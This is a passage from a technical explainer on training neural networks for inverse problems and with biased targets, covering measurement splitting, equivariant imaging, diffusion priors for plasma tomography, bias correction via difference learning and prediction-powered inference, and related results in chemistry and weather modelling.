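No reference method enters this loss, but it leaves the null space undetermined. Tachella and Davies give the general form of the functions that fit noiseless measurements perfectly:

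$$f(x)=A^{+}x+(I-A^{+}A)\,v(x)$$

Here $A^{+}x$ is the smallest image that fits the readings. The factor $I-A^{+}A$ keeps only the null-space part of $v(x)$, so the loss is zero for any function $v$. In the four-pixel example with totals of 4, the loss is zero for the uniform image, both diagonals and the image with negative pixels.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the output image is $2A^{T}(Af(x)-x)$, and every vector of the form $A^{T}r$ is perpendicular to the null space of $A$. Training therefore never pushes the null-space part of the image towards the truth, however much data is used. That part depends instead on the network's architecture and starting weights. At JET, this would apply to roughly 22,490 of the 22,540 dimensions of each image.

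A network with zero loss also reproduces the noise in the readings. Stein's estimate, applied to the readings instead of the pixels, can correct for this, but it doesn't help with the null space.

In *Equivariant Splitting*, Sechaud, Scanvic and colleagues (2025) show how little a network can learn from this loss. They trained one to fill in photographs missing about 70% of their pixel values, always in the same places. Its output had a PSNR of 8.22 dB, the same as the incomplete photographs. On real MRI data, a network trained this way scored 23.63 dB, the same as a plain inverse Fourier transform.

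### Hiding part of each measurement

The missing information can come from measuring different objects in different ways. An MRI scanner, for example, can sample different points of k-space in each scan. Each sampling pattern has its own null space, so an image component that is invisible in one patient's scan may be visible in another's.

Counting equations gives a lower bound on how many different operators this takes. If $G$ operators all measured the same object of $n$ pixels, with $m$ readings each, they would supply $mG$ equations for $n$ unknowns, so $G$ must be at least $n/m$. More precisely, the average of $A^{T}A$ over the operators must be invertible, which means that every pattern is visible to at least one of them. JET had only one layout of its lines of sight, with 50 readings for 22,540 pixels, and would have needed at least 451 different layouts.

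Varied operators are not sufficient, because a network can still reach zero loss by returning $A^{+}x$ for each scan. Measurement splitting prevents this by hiding some of the readings. The network receives only a part, $x_1$, along with the operator $A_1$ that produced it, and the loss compares its output with all the readings. Without noise, $x=Az$, and the average loss becomes

$$E\lVert Af(x_1)-x\rVert^2=E\big[(f(x_1)-z)^{T}Q\,(f(x_1)-z)\big],\qquad Q=E[A^{T}A\mid A_1]$$

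The matrix $Q$ averages over all the complete operators that could have contained $A_1$. If $Q$ is invertible, every error in the image raises the loss. The best output is then the conditional mean $E[z\mid x_1]$, which supervised training on the ground truth would also give for the same input.

Suppose that physicists measure the row and column totals of every four-pixel object and also measure the top-left pixel of one object in ten, chosen at random. The network receives only the totals. All the totals are 4, and the main diagonal is bright in 70% of objects and the other diagonal in the rest. The loss is lowest when the network outputs $0.7\times4=2.8$ for the top-left pixel, and the totals then fix the rest of the image:

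$$\begin{pmatrix}2.8&1.2\\1.2&2.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Supervised training with squared error would give the same image, although nobody measured the top-left pixel in 90% of the objects. But this result depends on choosing at random which objects get the extra reading. If the physicists took the extra reading only when they expected a bright top-left pixel, and were always right, the network would learn to output 4 there for every object.

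In photographs with missing pixels, one can calculate how often the loss tests a pixel that the network did not receive. If each pixel has a probability $p$ of being recorded, and each recorded pixel a probability $q$ of going into the input, Tachella and Davies derive

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $q=0.5$, this is 18%, which is enough for the theory. If a pixel is never recorded, its value is zero and the network's output there is arbitrary.

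*Self-Supervised Learning of Physics-Guided Reconstruction Neural Networks without Fully-Sampled Reference Data* (2019) introduced a version for MRI, called self-supervised learning via data undersampling (SSDU). The method divides each scan's measured k-space points at random into two sets. An unrolled network receives one set, $x_1$, and the loss uses only the other, $x_2$:

$$\lVert A_2f(x_1)-x_2\rVert^2$$

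After training, the network receives all the measured points, as *Multi-Mask Self-Supervised Learning for Physics-Guided Neural Networks in Highly Accelerated MRI* (2020) explains. If the noise in the hidden points is independent of the noise in the input, it averages out during training, as in Noise2Noise. *Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) concludes that the network learns to output an image whose computed readings match noise-free versions of the acquired ones.

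The 2019 study also trained on brain scans that the scanner had shortened from the start, so no complete version existed for supervised training. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* that SSDU performed comparably to supervised training.

The guarantee for SSDU is weaker than for the full splitting loss. The SSDU loss excludes the points given to the network, so $Q$ is not invertible for any single split. A suitably weighted average of the outputs from many splits can solve this. Tachella and Davies note that researchers often use a single split or equal weights, neither of which has this guarantee.

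MRI scans usually sample the centre of k-space, which holds the coarse features of the image, more densely than the edges, which hold the fine detail. An unweighted loss therefore emphasizes coarse features. Heckel and colleagues describe two studies that improved results by giving the centre less weight and the edges more. With unlimited data the weights wouldn't change the best output, but they help a network that learns from a limited number of scans.

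The same review describes k-band, a method for training networks without full-resolution scans. For each patient, the scanner measures only a band through the centre of k-space, so the scan is sharp in one direction and blurred in the other. The band's angle varies randomly between patients, and together the bands cover all of k-space. Networks trained on these bands performed comparably to those trained on high-resolution data.

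### Assuming that rotated objects are equally plausible

Many instruments measure every object in the same way. Equivariant imaging makes up for this by assuming that the set of possible objects stays the same under a transformation $T$, such as a rotation or a shift. The readings then have two equally valid interpretations:

$$x=Az=(AT)(T^{-1}z)$$

The same measurements could come from the object $z$ measured by the real instrument, or from a transformed object measured by a transformed instrument. If both objects are plausible, one instrument provides the same kind of variety as several.

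Suppose a camera takes 2×2 images but never records the bottom-right pixel. If objects occur in every orientation, the network can learn what belongs in that corner from the other three.

But rotation doesn't help with the row and column detectors. Their invisible pattern has +1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other, and a quarter turn only flips the signs, so the pattern stays invisible. More generally, a transformation adds nothing if applying it before or after $A^{T}A$ gives the same result. Shifts therefore don't help with MRI or blurred images. Rotations can help if the sampling pattern or the blur has a direction. For blur that is the same in all directions, researchers can use changes of scale.

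The equivariant imaging loss is

$$\lVert Af(x)-x\rVert^2+\lambda\,E_T\lVert f(ATf(x))-Tf(x)\rVert^2$$

To compute the second term, software rotates the network's image, calculates what the instrument would record and runs the network on those readings. The new image should match the rotated one.

More than $2k+n/G+1$ readings are enough to identify the set of objects from the measurements if $k$ numbers can describe each object, the operator is typical and the group of $G$ transformations is suitable. But the loss also relies on the readings almost determining each object. If several quite different objects fit the same readings, the conditional mean is a blend of them and may not satisfy the second term, so equivariant imaging may not recover the supervised solution.

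Sechaud and colleagues avoid this assumption by combining symmetry with splitting. They hide part of each measurement and treat the rest as the output of a rotated or shifted instrument, $AT$. The best output is again $E[z\mid x_1]$ if the transformed objects are exactly as probable as the originals, the measurements are noiseless, and $Q$, now averaged over the transformed operators, is invertible. For Gaussian noise of known strength, they use Recorrupted2Recorrupted for the part of the loss that compares the network's output with its input.

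The network's design can make this cheap to compute. Suppose that transforming the operator always transforms the network's output in the corresponding way:

$$f(x,AT)=T^{-1}f(x,A)$$

The loss is then the same for every $T$, so ordinary splitting with the one real operator is enough. Equivariant imaging needs two or three runs of the network per training step.

To test their method, Sechaud and colleagues trained networks of the same design with each loss. The photographs had about 30% of their pixel values, the MRI scans were eight times faster than complete ones, and the CT scans had 50 projection angles. These are the average PSNRs in decibels:

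| Task | Supervised | Equivariant splitting | Equivariant imaging | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 28.46 | 27.45 | 25.89 | 8.22 |
| MRI, simulated measurements | 28.74 | 28.54 | 27.88 | 23.62 |
| MRI, real measurements | 28.81 | 28.30 | 27.88 | 23.63 |
| CT | 33.99 | 32.62 | 28.61 | 25.59 |

Equivariant splitting had an RMSE about 2% higher than supervised training on simulated MRI, 6% higher on real MRI, 12% higher on photographs and 17% higher on CT. With equivariant imaging, the CT error was 86% higher. The equivariant splitting results are impressive for networks that never received a complete image. However, except for the real MRI data, the researchers simulated the measurements with the same operator used in training, so most of the tests measure performance when the operator is exactly right.

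The theory also does not fully explain the success, because networks without the symmetric design did almost as well with the splitting loss, scoring 27.20 dB on photographs and 28.18 dB on simulated MRI. Sechaud and colleagues found that these networks had become fairly symmetric during training, which may explain their scores, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will happen.

JET's plasmas have no suitable symmetry. The divertor is always at the bottom, so turning an image upside down or shifting it does not give a plausible plasma. Brightening the whole image gives a plausible one but adds no information about the null space, because all the readings rise in proportion. With one layout and no useful symmetry, the missing information has to come from knowledge of what plasmas look like.

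### Learning from simulated plasmas

In a simulation, the true value of every pixel is known. The simplest approach is to generate many objects, compute their readings with the forward operator and train a network on the pairs, as in the small phantom test at JET. The trained network works only for the simulated detector layout.

In *Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography*, Hamm and colleagues applied a more flexible method to soft X-ray images from TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They avoided training on existing reconstructions because a network would learn to reproduce their regularization and artifacts. Those reconstructions are usually smoothed along the magnetic surfaces, which weakens features that don't follow the surfaces and carries any error in the estimated magnetic field into the image.

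Instead, they generated 100,000 phantoms of 120 by 40 pixels, using a procedure Hamm and colleagues had developed for *Tomography for Plasma Imaging*. Each phantom starts from a realistic TCV magnetic field and combines a background of emission with a disturbance. Some are brightest at the centre, some are hollow, and others are brighter on one side or at the top or bottom.

They used the phantoms to train a diffusion model. During training, software adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to a phantom $z$, and a small U-Net with about 200,000 weights learns to recover the phantom from the noisy version $z_\sigma$. With squared error, the best output is the conditional mean $E[z\mid z_\sigma]$. Tweedie's formula relates this to the probability $p_\sigma$ of the noisy images:

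$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(z_\sigma)=\frac{E[z\mid z_\sigma]-z_\sigma}{\sigma^2}$$

The denoiser's correction therefore points towards more probable images. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blurred average of the phantoms, so the method starts from pure noise and removes it in 250 small steps, adding some fresh noise after each. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor and did not involve the detectors or the magnetic field.

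The measurements enter only when the method reconstructs an image, using an algorithm called DiffPIR. At each step $t$, the network first produces a denoised image $\hat z$. The algorithm then finds an image that fits the readings while staying close to $\hat z$:

$$\tilde z=\arg\min_z\;\lVert x-Az\rVert^2+\rho_t\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\lambda\eta^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level of the detectors, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step and $\lambda$ is an adjustable constant. If a detector measured one pixel directly, the solution would be a weighted average, $(x+\rho_t\hat z)/(1+\rho_t)$. With $\lambda=100$, one of the values used in the study, the reading $x$ gets 99% of the weight when $\sigma_t$ is 100 times $\eta$, half when it is 10 times $\eta$ and 1% when the two are equal. The solution therefore depends mostly on the measurements in the early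 steps and on the learned prior in the late ones.

The full solution shows where the null-space part of the image comes from:

$$\tilde z=\hat z+A^{T}(AA^{T}+\rho_tI)^{-1}(x-A\hat z)$$

The correction has the form $A^{T}r$, so it leaves the null-space part of $\hat z$ unchanged. The network fills in that part based on what accompanied similar visible features in the phantoms.

Hamm and colleagues ran the algorithm from 100 random starting points for each set of readings, which took about 10 seconds. They used the average of the 100 images as the reconstruction and their spread as the uncertainty. Because the prior is separate from the detectors, a physicist can leave out a faulty detector or switch to a different layout without retraining.

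They tested the method on 1,000 new phantoms and three detector systems: SXR, with 100 detectors in five cameras; a planned upgrade of DMPX, with 256 detectors in four cameras; and Pilatus, with 80 detectors in a single camera. The baseline was a conventional method that favours smoothness along the magnetic surfaces and, unlike the diffusion method, received the magnetic field. The noise was about 1%, 5% or 10% of the average reading. These are the average PSNRs in decibels, with the better of two versions of the baseline for Pilatus:

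| System | Method | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXR | Smoothness baseline | 37.1 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| SXR | Diffusion | 47.1 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| DMPX | Smoothness baseline | 34.6 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| DMPX | Diffusion | 41.6 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| Pilatus | Smoothness baseline | 29.9 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Pilatus | Diffusion | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| Pilatus | Diffusion with magnetic field | 32.9 | 32.1 | 30.9 |

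For SXR, the diffusion method's RMSE was about a third of the baseline's at the lowest noise level and a little over half at the highest. It recovered hollow centres and small sharp features that the baseline blurred. In the SXR and DMPX tests, its uncertainty estimates also correlated two to three times more strongly with the actual errors than the baseline's did.

With Pilatus, the diffusion method's error was more than twice the baseline's. A single camera can't show how far along its line of sight the radiation originates, and the phantoms didn't supply enough information to locate the plasma. Restricting the image to the plasma core removed most of the extra error. Adding the baseline's smoothness along the magnetic surfaces then made the combined method better than either alone, though its uncertainty estimates were too small.

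These tests favour the diffusion method because the same procedure generated the training and test phantoms. The reconstruction also used the same forward operator that produced the simulated readings, and the methods received the correct noise level. The results are good evidence that a prior matching the plasmas can greatly outperform smoothness, but real plasmas may match the prior less well.

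The real SXR data had no ground truth, but the two methods produced broadly similar images. At one moment in a TCV pulse, the baseline showed a hollow ring, while the diffusion average showed more radiation at either the top or the bottom. The 100 individual diffusion images included both patterns and a few with a central peak. The readings therefore didn't determine the shape, although a central peak looked unlikely. The researchers had to rescale the real readings to the brightness of the training phantoms, because the prior worked poorly at other brightness levels.

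Hamm and colleagues then simulated two kinds of emission that were missing from the training data. One was a doublet, a plasma with two separate lobes. The diffusion method recovered both lobes, and its accuracy fell between those of the two versions of the baseline. The other was a normal plasma with a small bright spot where the exhaust strikes the wall. The diffusion method left out the spot. When allowed to place radiation outside the core, the baseline reconstructed some there but smeared it along the path of the exhaust.

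The researchers attribute the difference to the convolutional network learning small structures rather than whole plasmas. The doublet was a new arrangement of familiar structures, but the training phantoms contained nothing like the bright spot. The 100 images were noisier than usual in both cases, which could warn a physicist that something was wrong, but their spread didn't show where the spot was missing. The detectors recorded radiation from the spot, so comparing the readings computed from the image with the real ones might also reveal the omission.

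Hamm and colleagues recommend comparing the output of such a prior with that of a simpler method and testing the prior on features it might miss. They consider bolometry a promising next application. It would need a large new set of phantoms that includes radiation from the plasma's edge and the divertor, where small bright spots are common.

### How wrong assumptions become systematic errors

Self-supervised training relies on the forward operator and on assumptions about the noise. Training on simulated objects usually relies on both too, and it also needs the objects to be realistic. If an assumption is wrong in the same way for every example, training doesn't average out the resulting error.

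If every detector reads 10% too high and the forward operator doesn't include this calibration error, a network that fits the readings makes the visible part of every image 10% too bright. The readings are consistent with each other, so the misfit is zero.

An error in a single detector is easier to find. If only the top-row detector in the four-pixel example reads 10% too high, it records 4.4 instead of 4. The least-squares image is then 0.15 too high in each top pixel and 0.05 too low in each bottom one, which leaves a misfit of 0.1 in every reading. Noise could hide a misfit this small in a single measurement, but averaging each detector's misfit over many objects would reveal it.

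Tachella and Davies suggest that the accuracy of the forward operator should probably be considered first when choosing a method. Heckel and colleagues write that in MRI the operator may be only partly known because of patient movement, errors in the scanner's path through k-space and an uneven magnetic field. One remedy is to estimate the unknown quantities together with the image, as some researchers do for receiver coil sensitivity.

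Assuming a symmetry that the images don't have can cause an error that the measurements can't reveal. Suppose the bottom-right pixel, which the camera in the earlier example never records, always has a true brightness of 8, while the other pixels vary independently around an average of 2. A network trained with equivariant splitting, on the assumption that all orientations are equally likely, would learn to output 2 for that pixel, which is 6 too low every time. The held-out loss would not show this error, because the camera never measures that pixel.

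Unrealistic simulations have a similar effect. In the earlier example with one number, the truth and the noise both have variance 1, and the best estimate from a reading $x$ is $0.5x$. Suppose the simulated truths vary too little, with a variance of only 0.25. A network trained on them learns

$$f(x)=\frac{0.25}{0.25+1}\,x=0.2x$$

The network's mean squared error is 0.20 on held-out simulations. On real data it is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate. The network underestimates every large deviation from the average. Its output differs from the best estimate by $-0.3x$, a systematic error that depends on the input and that testing on more simulations of the same kind would not reveal.

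To reduce such errors, researchers can train the network on simulations and then fine-tune it on real measurements with a self-supervised loss. Tachella and Davies write that a couple of samples are often enough, and that fine-tuning can significantly improve results on data unlike the original training data. With a single detector layout and no useful symmetry, as at JET, fine-tuning would directly correct only the part of the image that affects the readings. The rest, in the null space, would still depend on the simulations.

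## Correcting systematic errors in the targets

Because training copies systematic errors, correcting them takes information from outside the training set.

### Why the training data cannot reveal the bias

Two versions of JET could produce the same bolometer readings from different plasmas. In the first, every bolometer reads 20% too high. In the second, the bolometers are accurate and the plasmas are 20% brighter than in the first. The reconstructions would also be the same, so a network trained on either archive would learn the same function. Its output would be 20% too high for the first machine and correct for the second.

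In general, an archive determines only the average target for each input, which is the average truth plus the bias $b(x)$. Adding any function $c(x)$ to the truth and subtracting it from the bias leaves this sum unchanged, so more data, a larger network or a different loss cannot separate the two.

Engineers have the same problem when they tune a simulator to match measurements. In a standard approach from 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan model each measurement as

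$$\eta(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $\delta$ the simulator's own error and $\varepsilon$ noise. Suppose the simulator computes $\theta x$ and the measurements follow $3x$. Then $\theta=3$ with no simulator error fits perfectly, but so does $\theta=2$ with an error of $\delta(x)=x$. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reports that only advance knowledge of the form of $\delta$ reduces the resulting bias in $\theta$. The initial assumptions about $\delta$ can keep affecting the estimate of $\theta$ however much data arrives, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026).

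When the measurements are also biased, a prediction should include the physics that the simulator lacks but leave out the bias in the data. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) points out that without prior information the missing physics and the data bias merge into one term, which makes it impossible to remove the bias from the predictions.

### Undoing a known distortion

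Sometimes a researcher knows how the reference method distorts the truth. Suppose the targets are $t=Kz+e$, where $K$ is a known linear blur and the error $e$ averages to zero for each input. The loss can then apply the same blur to the network's output before comparing it with the target:

$$\lVert Kf(x)-t\rVert^2$$

The loss is lowest when $Kf(x)=E[t\mid x]=K\,E[z\mid x]$. If $K$ doesn't completely remove any component of the signal, the best output is $E[z\mid x]$, the same as with unblurred targets. The peak that smoothing had lowered to 0.71 then returns to its true height of 1. For class labels, a transition matrix takes the place of $K$.

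The correction amplifies noise. If $K$ reduces a wave to a fraction $h$ of its amplitude, the network has to divide the blurred amplitude by $h$ to recover it. Any error in that amplitude grows by $1/h$, and its variance by $1/h^2$. For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the factors are:

| Wavelength (pixels) | Share of amplitude that passes | Growth in noise variance |
|---|---|---|
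| 20 | 82% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 45% | 4.9 times |
| 5.86 | 10% | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.7% | about 19,000 times |

If the noise in the targets is independent of the input, training removes much of it, but whatever remains is multiplied by these factors. Fine detail is also slow to learn, because the curvature of the loss is proportional to $h^2$. A wave with $h=0.1$ has 1% of the curvature of one with $h=1$, so stopping training early leaves out most of that wave. Where $h=0$, the loss is the same for every amplitude, so recovering the detail requires another assumption.

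*Improving Blind Spot Denoising for Microscopy* (Goncharova et al., 2020) applies this kind of loss to fluorescence microscopy, where the optics blur every image. The network outputs a sharp image, software blurs it, and the loss compares the blurred image with noisy pixels hidden from the network, as in Noise2Void. An extra penalty discourages negative values, because a sample cannot contain a negative amount of fluorescent material.

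The blurred output was considerably cleaner than that of ordinary Noise2Void, which often contains artifacts too fine for any microscope to record. Goncharova and colleagues also found the sharp image, a by-product of the method, visually convincing. However, they did not know the microscopes' true blur and assumed a standard deviation of 1 pixel for every dataset, so their results are better evidence for the denoising than for the recovered detail.

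A wrong $K$ produces a new bias. Suppose the reference method blurs by 1.5 pixels and the researcher assumes 2. For a true peak with a width of 2 pixels and a height of 1, the network learns a peak with a width of $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2-2^2}=1.5$ pixels and a height of 1.33. The loss is still zero, because blurring this peak by 2 pixels reproduces the target exactly. A researcher can test the correction on phantoms with peaks of several widths by checking that the network returns each peak at its true height.

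At JET, this loss would achieve little. If we treat the reference algorithm as linear, the target is $t=Mx$ and the distortion is $K=MA$, so the loss becomes

$$\lVert M(Af(x)-x)\rVert^2$$

This is a weighted version of the earlier loss on the measurements, so it also cannot detect errors in the null space. The target also still shares its noise with the input.

### Learning the difference from a few accurate targets

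When nobody knows the distortion, a small number of accurate values can reveal it. Suppose the cheap targets are too high by 2 on average, and the difference between cheap and accurate values has a standard deviation of 3. With $n$ random samples, the 95% margin of error on the estimated bias is $1.96\times3/\sqrt n$. A margin of 0.5 takes

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times3}{0.5}\right)^2\approx139$$

accurate samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the bias differs between ten types of input, each type needs its own 139, or about 1,390 in all.

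It helps to measure the difference between the accurate and approximate values rather than the accurate value alone. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10, estimating their average to within 0.5 without the approximate values would take 1,537 samples.

Difference learning, or Δ-learning, extends this to a bias that varies with the input. A model learns the gap between accurate values and those from a faster, less accurate method, using the samples that have both. The final prediction is the faster method's value plus the learned gap. In chemistry this gap is usually smaller and smoother than the total energy, so it takes little data to learn, as Gardner, Schulz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*. The disadvantage is having to run the faster method for every new case. At JET, where the reference method is the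 slow step, it would make more sense to add the correction to the network's output.

To test the correction, a researcher should set aside some accurate samples before fitting it. The average remaining difference on those samples should be close to zero, both overall and within groups such as bright and dim plasmas. The researcher should also check that the total error falls, because a correction fitted to too few samples can remove the average bias but add noise to individual predictions.

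### Pretraining on cheap targets

A network can also be trained first on many targets that are quick to compute (pretraining), then on a few accurate ones (fine-tuning). Gardner and colleagues tested this on about 500,000 arrangements of small molecules with energies from both DFT and coupled cluster, which is more accurate but takes much more computation. They split the data by chemical formula, so the test molecules had formulas that were not in the training data. The table shows how much pretraining reduced the error on coupled-cluster energies, compared with training on those energies alone.

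| Arrangements with DFT targets | With 1,000 accurate energies | With 100,000 accurate energies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% lower | 50% lower |
| 174,000 | 92% lower | 70% lower |

Pretraining on more DFT data did not reduce the bias learned from it. Before fine-tuning, every network was off by about 18 meV per atom, which is also the average difference between the DFT and coupled-cluster energies after allowing for constant offsets. But with more DFT data, the network learned more about how energy depends on the arrangement of atoms, which made the later correction easier to learn. Halving the error on the DFT task reduced the error after fine-tuning by about 60%.

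Approximate targets helped more when they were more accurate. xTB, a faster method that differed from coupled cluster by 47 meV per atom, gave a smaller improvement than DFT for the same number of structures. When the approximate and accurate targets covered the same structures, DFT energies alone gave no benefit, but DFT energies and forces together reduced the error by up to 65%. Training one network on both methods at once, with a separate output for each, reduced the error by 55%.

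These figures do not show that one method is best in general. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) finds no clear evidence that fine-tuning, difference learning or mixed training consistently does best.

Ko and Ong (2024) tested mixed training in *Data-Efficient Construction of High-Fidelity Graph Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They used two DFT functionals, which are different approximations for how electrons interact: the faster PBE and the more accurate SCAN. Their network receives a label with each structure identifying the functional that produced the target. For silicon, they trained on 80% of the PBE data and 10% of the SCAN data. The errors against SCAN were 32 meV per atom for energies and 100 meV/Å for forces, compared with 62 and 127 for a network trained on the same SCAN data alone. The mixed network was about as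 accurate as one trained on eight times as much SCAN data. For water, where the faster functional was a variant of PBE, it was more accurate.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a 90:10 mix of PBE and SCAN data. It also reports that combining accurate energies with less accurate forces that take less compute can work nearly as well as using accurate values for both, but says it is unclear whether these savings in compute hold for much larger datasets.

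The choice of accurate samples matters as much as their number. When Ko and Ong took all their SCAN samples from silicon's ordinary diamond structure and slight distortions of it, the network's errors on other structures were extremely high. In simulations of amorphous silicon under pressure, it predicted a collapse at about 7 GPa instead of 15. Yet it predicted the stiffness of the diamond structure best, with an error of 7%, against 24% for a network trained on randomly chosen samples. For a different crystal structure, its error was 49%, against 4% for the network with random samples. A test on the diamond structure alone would have favoured the wrong network, so the accurate test samples need to cover every kind of input the network will be used on.

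### Correcting an average

Sometimes the goal is an average over many cases, such as the mean radiated power in thousands of plasmas. The network's individual outputs can then stay biased as long as the average is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). With $N$ cases that have only predictions and $n$ random cases that also have accurate values $y_i$, the estimate is

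$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)$$

*PERRY* (2025) explains that the first average uses the large dataset and the second corrects the bias in the first. Suppose the predictions for 100,000 cases average 52, and in 139 accurate samples the predictions are too high by 2 on average, with the same spread as before. The corrected average is 50, with a margin of about 0.5. The 139 accurate values alone would give a margin of 1.7.

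Prediction-powered inference does worse than using the accurate samples alone if the prediction errors vary more than the true values do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions according to their quality.

The correction can also make estimates much less precise. In *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, Nakamura (2025) used more than 200,000 speeches from the US Congress to compare how Democrats and Republicans spoke about immigrants. A classifier with an accuracy of about 65% had labelled their tone. Using its predictions directly gave a standard error of 0.003, which did not account for the classifier's mistakes. After a correction based on 3,643 human-labelled passages, the standard error was 0.020.

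The method also treats the accurate values as exact. In Nakamura's simulations, errors in the human labels left substantial bias in the corrected estimates, and the confidence intervals were wrong. It is therefore worth measuring some of the accurate samples twice, by independent methods if possible. A second random set of accurate values can test the corrected estimate, which should agree with the set's average to within their combined margins of error.

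### Calibrating on experiments

In chemistry, the accurate values can come from experiments. *Errors that matter* starts with five networks, each trained on a different DFT approximation, and combines their predictions $V_i$ with weights that add up to 1:

$$y=\sum_i w_i V_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The researchers chose the weights, and a range of plausible alternatives, to match experimental data. With outliers removed, the data covered the energies needed to break up 222 molecules, and the binding energies, atomic spacing and stiffness of 44 solids. They used the spread between the alternatives to estimate the error.

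The best combination was hardly more accurate than the best single network. Its error was lower for the molecules (0.29 eV per atom, compared with 0.33) but higher for the binding energies of solids (0.57, compared with 0.54). This is partly because weighting can only correct errors that differ among the five approximations. If all five predictions are too high by the same amount $c$, every allowed combination is also too high by $c$.

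The main benefit is the error estimate. To test it, the researchers simulated 21 liquids whose densities they had not used for calibration. With arsenic excluded, the typical density error was 0.44 g/cm³, the same as for the best single network. Larger estimated errors generally went with larger actual errors, over more than a tenfold range. This is good evidence that the estimates carry over to new properties. For the binding energies of solids, however, the smallest estimates were too low by about a factor of two.

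### Replacing the reference method

Replacing a biased reference may be better than correcting its output. In DFT, more precise numerical settings, like those in the beryllium experiment, cannot remove the functional's own error. Microsoft researchers therefore trained a new functional, Skala (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). Its training targets are about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from calculations that agree with experiment to within 1 kcal/mol.

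Skala had a weighted error of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 chemistry benchmarks. Its training data excluded molecules whose structures matched those in the benchmarks, except molecules of one or two atoms. The best conventional functional in the comparison had an error of 3.2 kcal/mol and takes more computation than Skala for large molecules.

A second test checked the new reference against more accurate calculations than those in its training data, using the energy needed to separate 200 molecules into atoms. The average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for the 183 molecules of a kind that the training data covered. It was 1.23 kcal/mol over all 200, so the other 17 had an average error of about 4.6. The new reference is therefore much better for the chemistry it was trained on, but still unreliable for molecules with more complicated electron behaviour.

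A functional can also predict accurate energies because an error in the electron density cancels another error. Luise and colleagues checked for this by computing dipole moments, which depend on how charge is distributed in a molecule. Skala had the lowest typical error of the eight functionals they compared. The test is not fully independent because they had monitored the same dipole data during training, but the training loss used only energies. Skala's predicted bond lengths and angles were also generally as good as or better than those of the other functionals.

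In weather and climate, observations can replace part of a reanalysis. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) did this in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*. They trained NeuralGCM, which combines the equations of atmospheric motion with a neural network, on satellite-based rainfall data from IMERG and took the other variables from the ERA5 reanalysis.

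In forecasts for 2020, a year outside the training data, the model predicted rainfall better than the European Centre's ensemble on all 15 days of the forecast. This was true when the forecasts were checked against IMERG and against GPCP, another observational dataset, which the researchers had not used in training. In long climate simulations, the model's average rainfall differed from IMERG by 0.45 mm per day, compared with 0.74 for conventional climate models. That comparison covered 2002 to 2014, which fell within the training period, so the 2020 forecasts are stronger evidence.

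Rainfall, evaporation and moisture in the air have to balance, but the new rainfall targets from IMERG were not consistent with the moisture in ERA5. Yuval and colleagues gave ERA5's humidity less weight in the loss, partly because it also differs from observations. Anyone who replaces one variable in a set of targets should check that the change has not made the others worse.

IMERG can underestimate light rain and overestimate heavy rain, and a network trained on it may learn both errors. For the heaviest daily rainfall of each year, the model differed from IMERG by only 25% more than GPCP did, so matching IMERG much more closely would not clearly make the model more accurate.

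### A partly corrected archive

Corrected targets do not always produce better forecasts. ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and the European Centre has released ERA5.1, a corrected version for those years. Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the correction in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*. During a sudden stratospheric warming, the strong winds that circle the Arctic in winter break down within days and the air above the pole warms by up to 50 °C.

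Retraining FM-Cast from scratch with ERA5.1 data for the affected years noticeably changed some of its forecasts of 18 events, often towards stronger winds or a later breakdown. But accuracy did not improve systematically, and events that had been hard to predict remained so.

Tao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Combining ERA5.1 for seven years with ERA5 for the rest may have introduced artificial jumps into the data. Each version of the model also had only 21 to 23 warming events to learn from, so even small changes in the data could affect the result.

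The detailed comparison may also have missed better forecasts at lower altitudes, where the cold bias lies. It used winds at the 10 hPa pressure level, about 30 km up, where ERA5 and ERA5.1 are almost identical. For the seven events from 1998 to 2004, the training data also excluded the test period, so they contained only two of the corrected years.

A more direct check would compare forecast temperatures in the lower stratosphere with weather-balloon measurements, before and after the correction. Retraining the network several times on each version of the data, from different random starting weights, would show how much of the change was due to chance.

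## Learning from wrong class labels

A classifier assigns each input to a category, such as "cat" or "tumour", so its targets are class labels. Each label is either right or wrong, whereas a pixel value can be slightly off. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and users usually pick the class with the highest probability. Wrong training labels distort these probabilities, but the right class may still have the highest one.

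### How wrong labels change the probabilities

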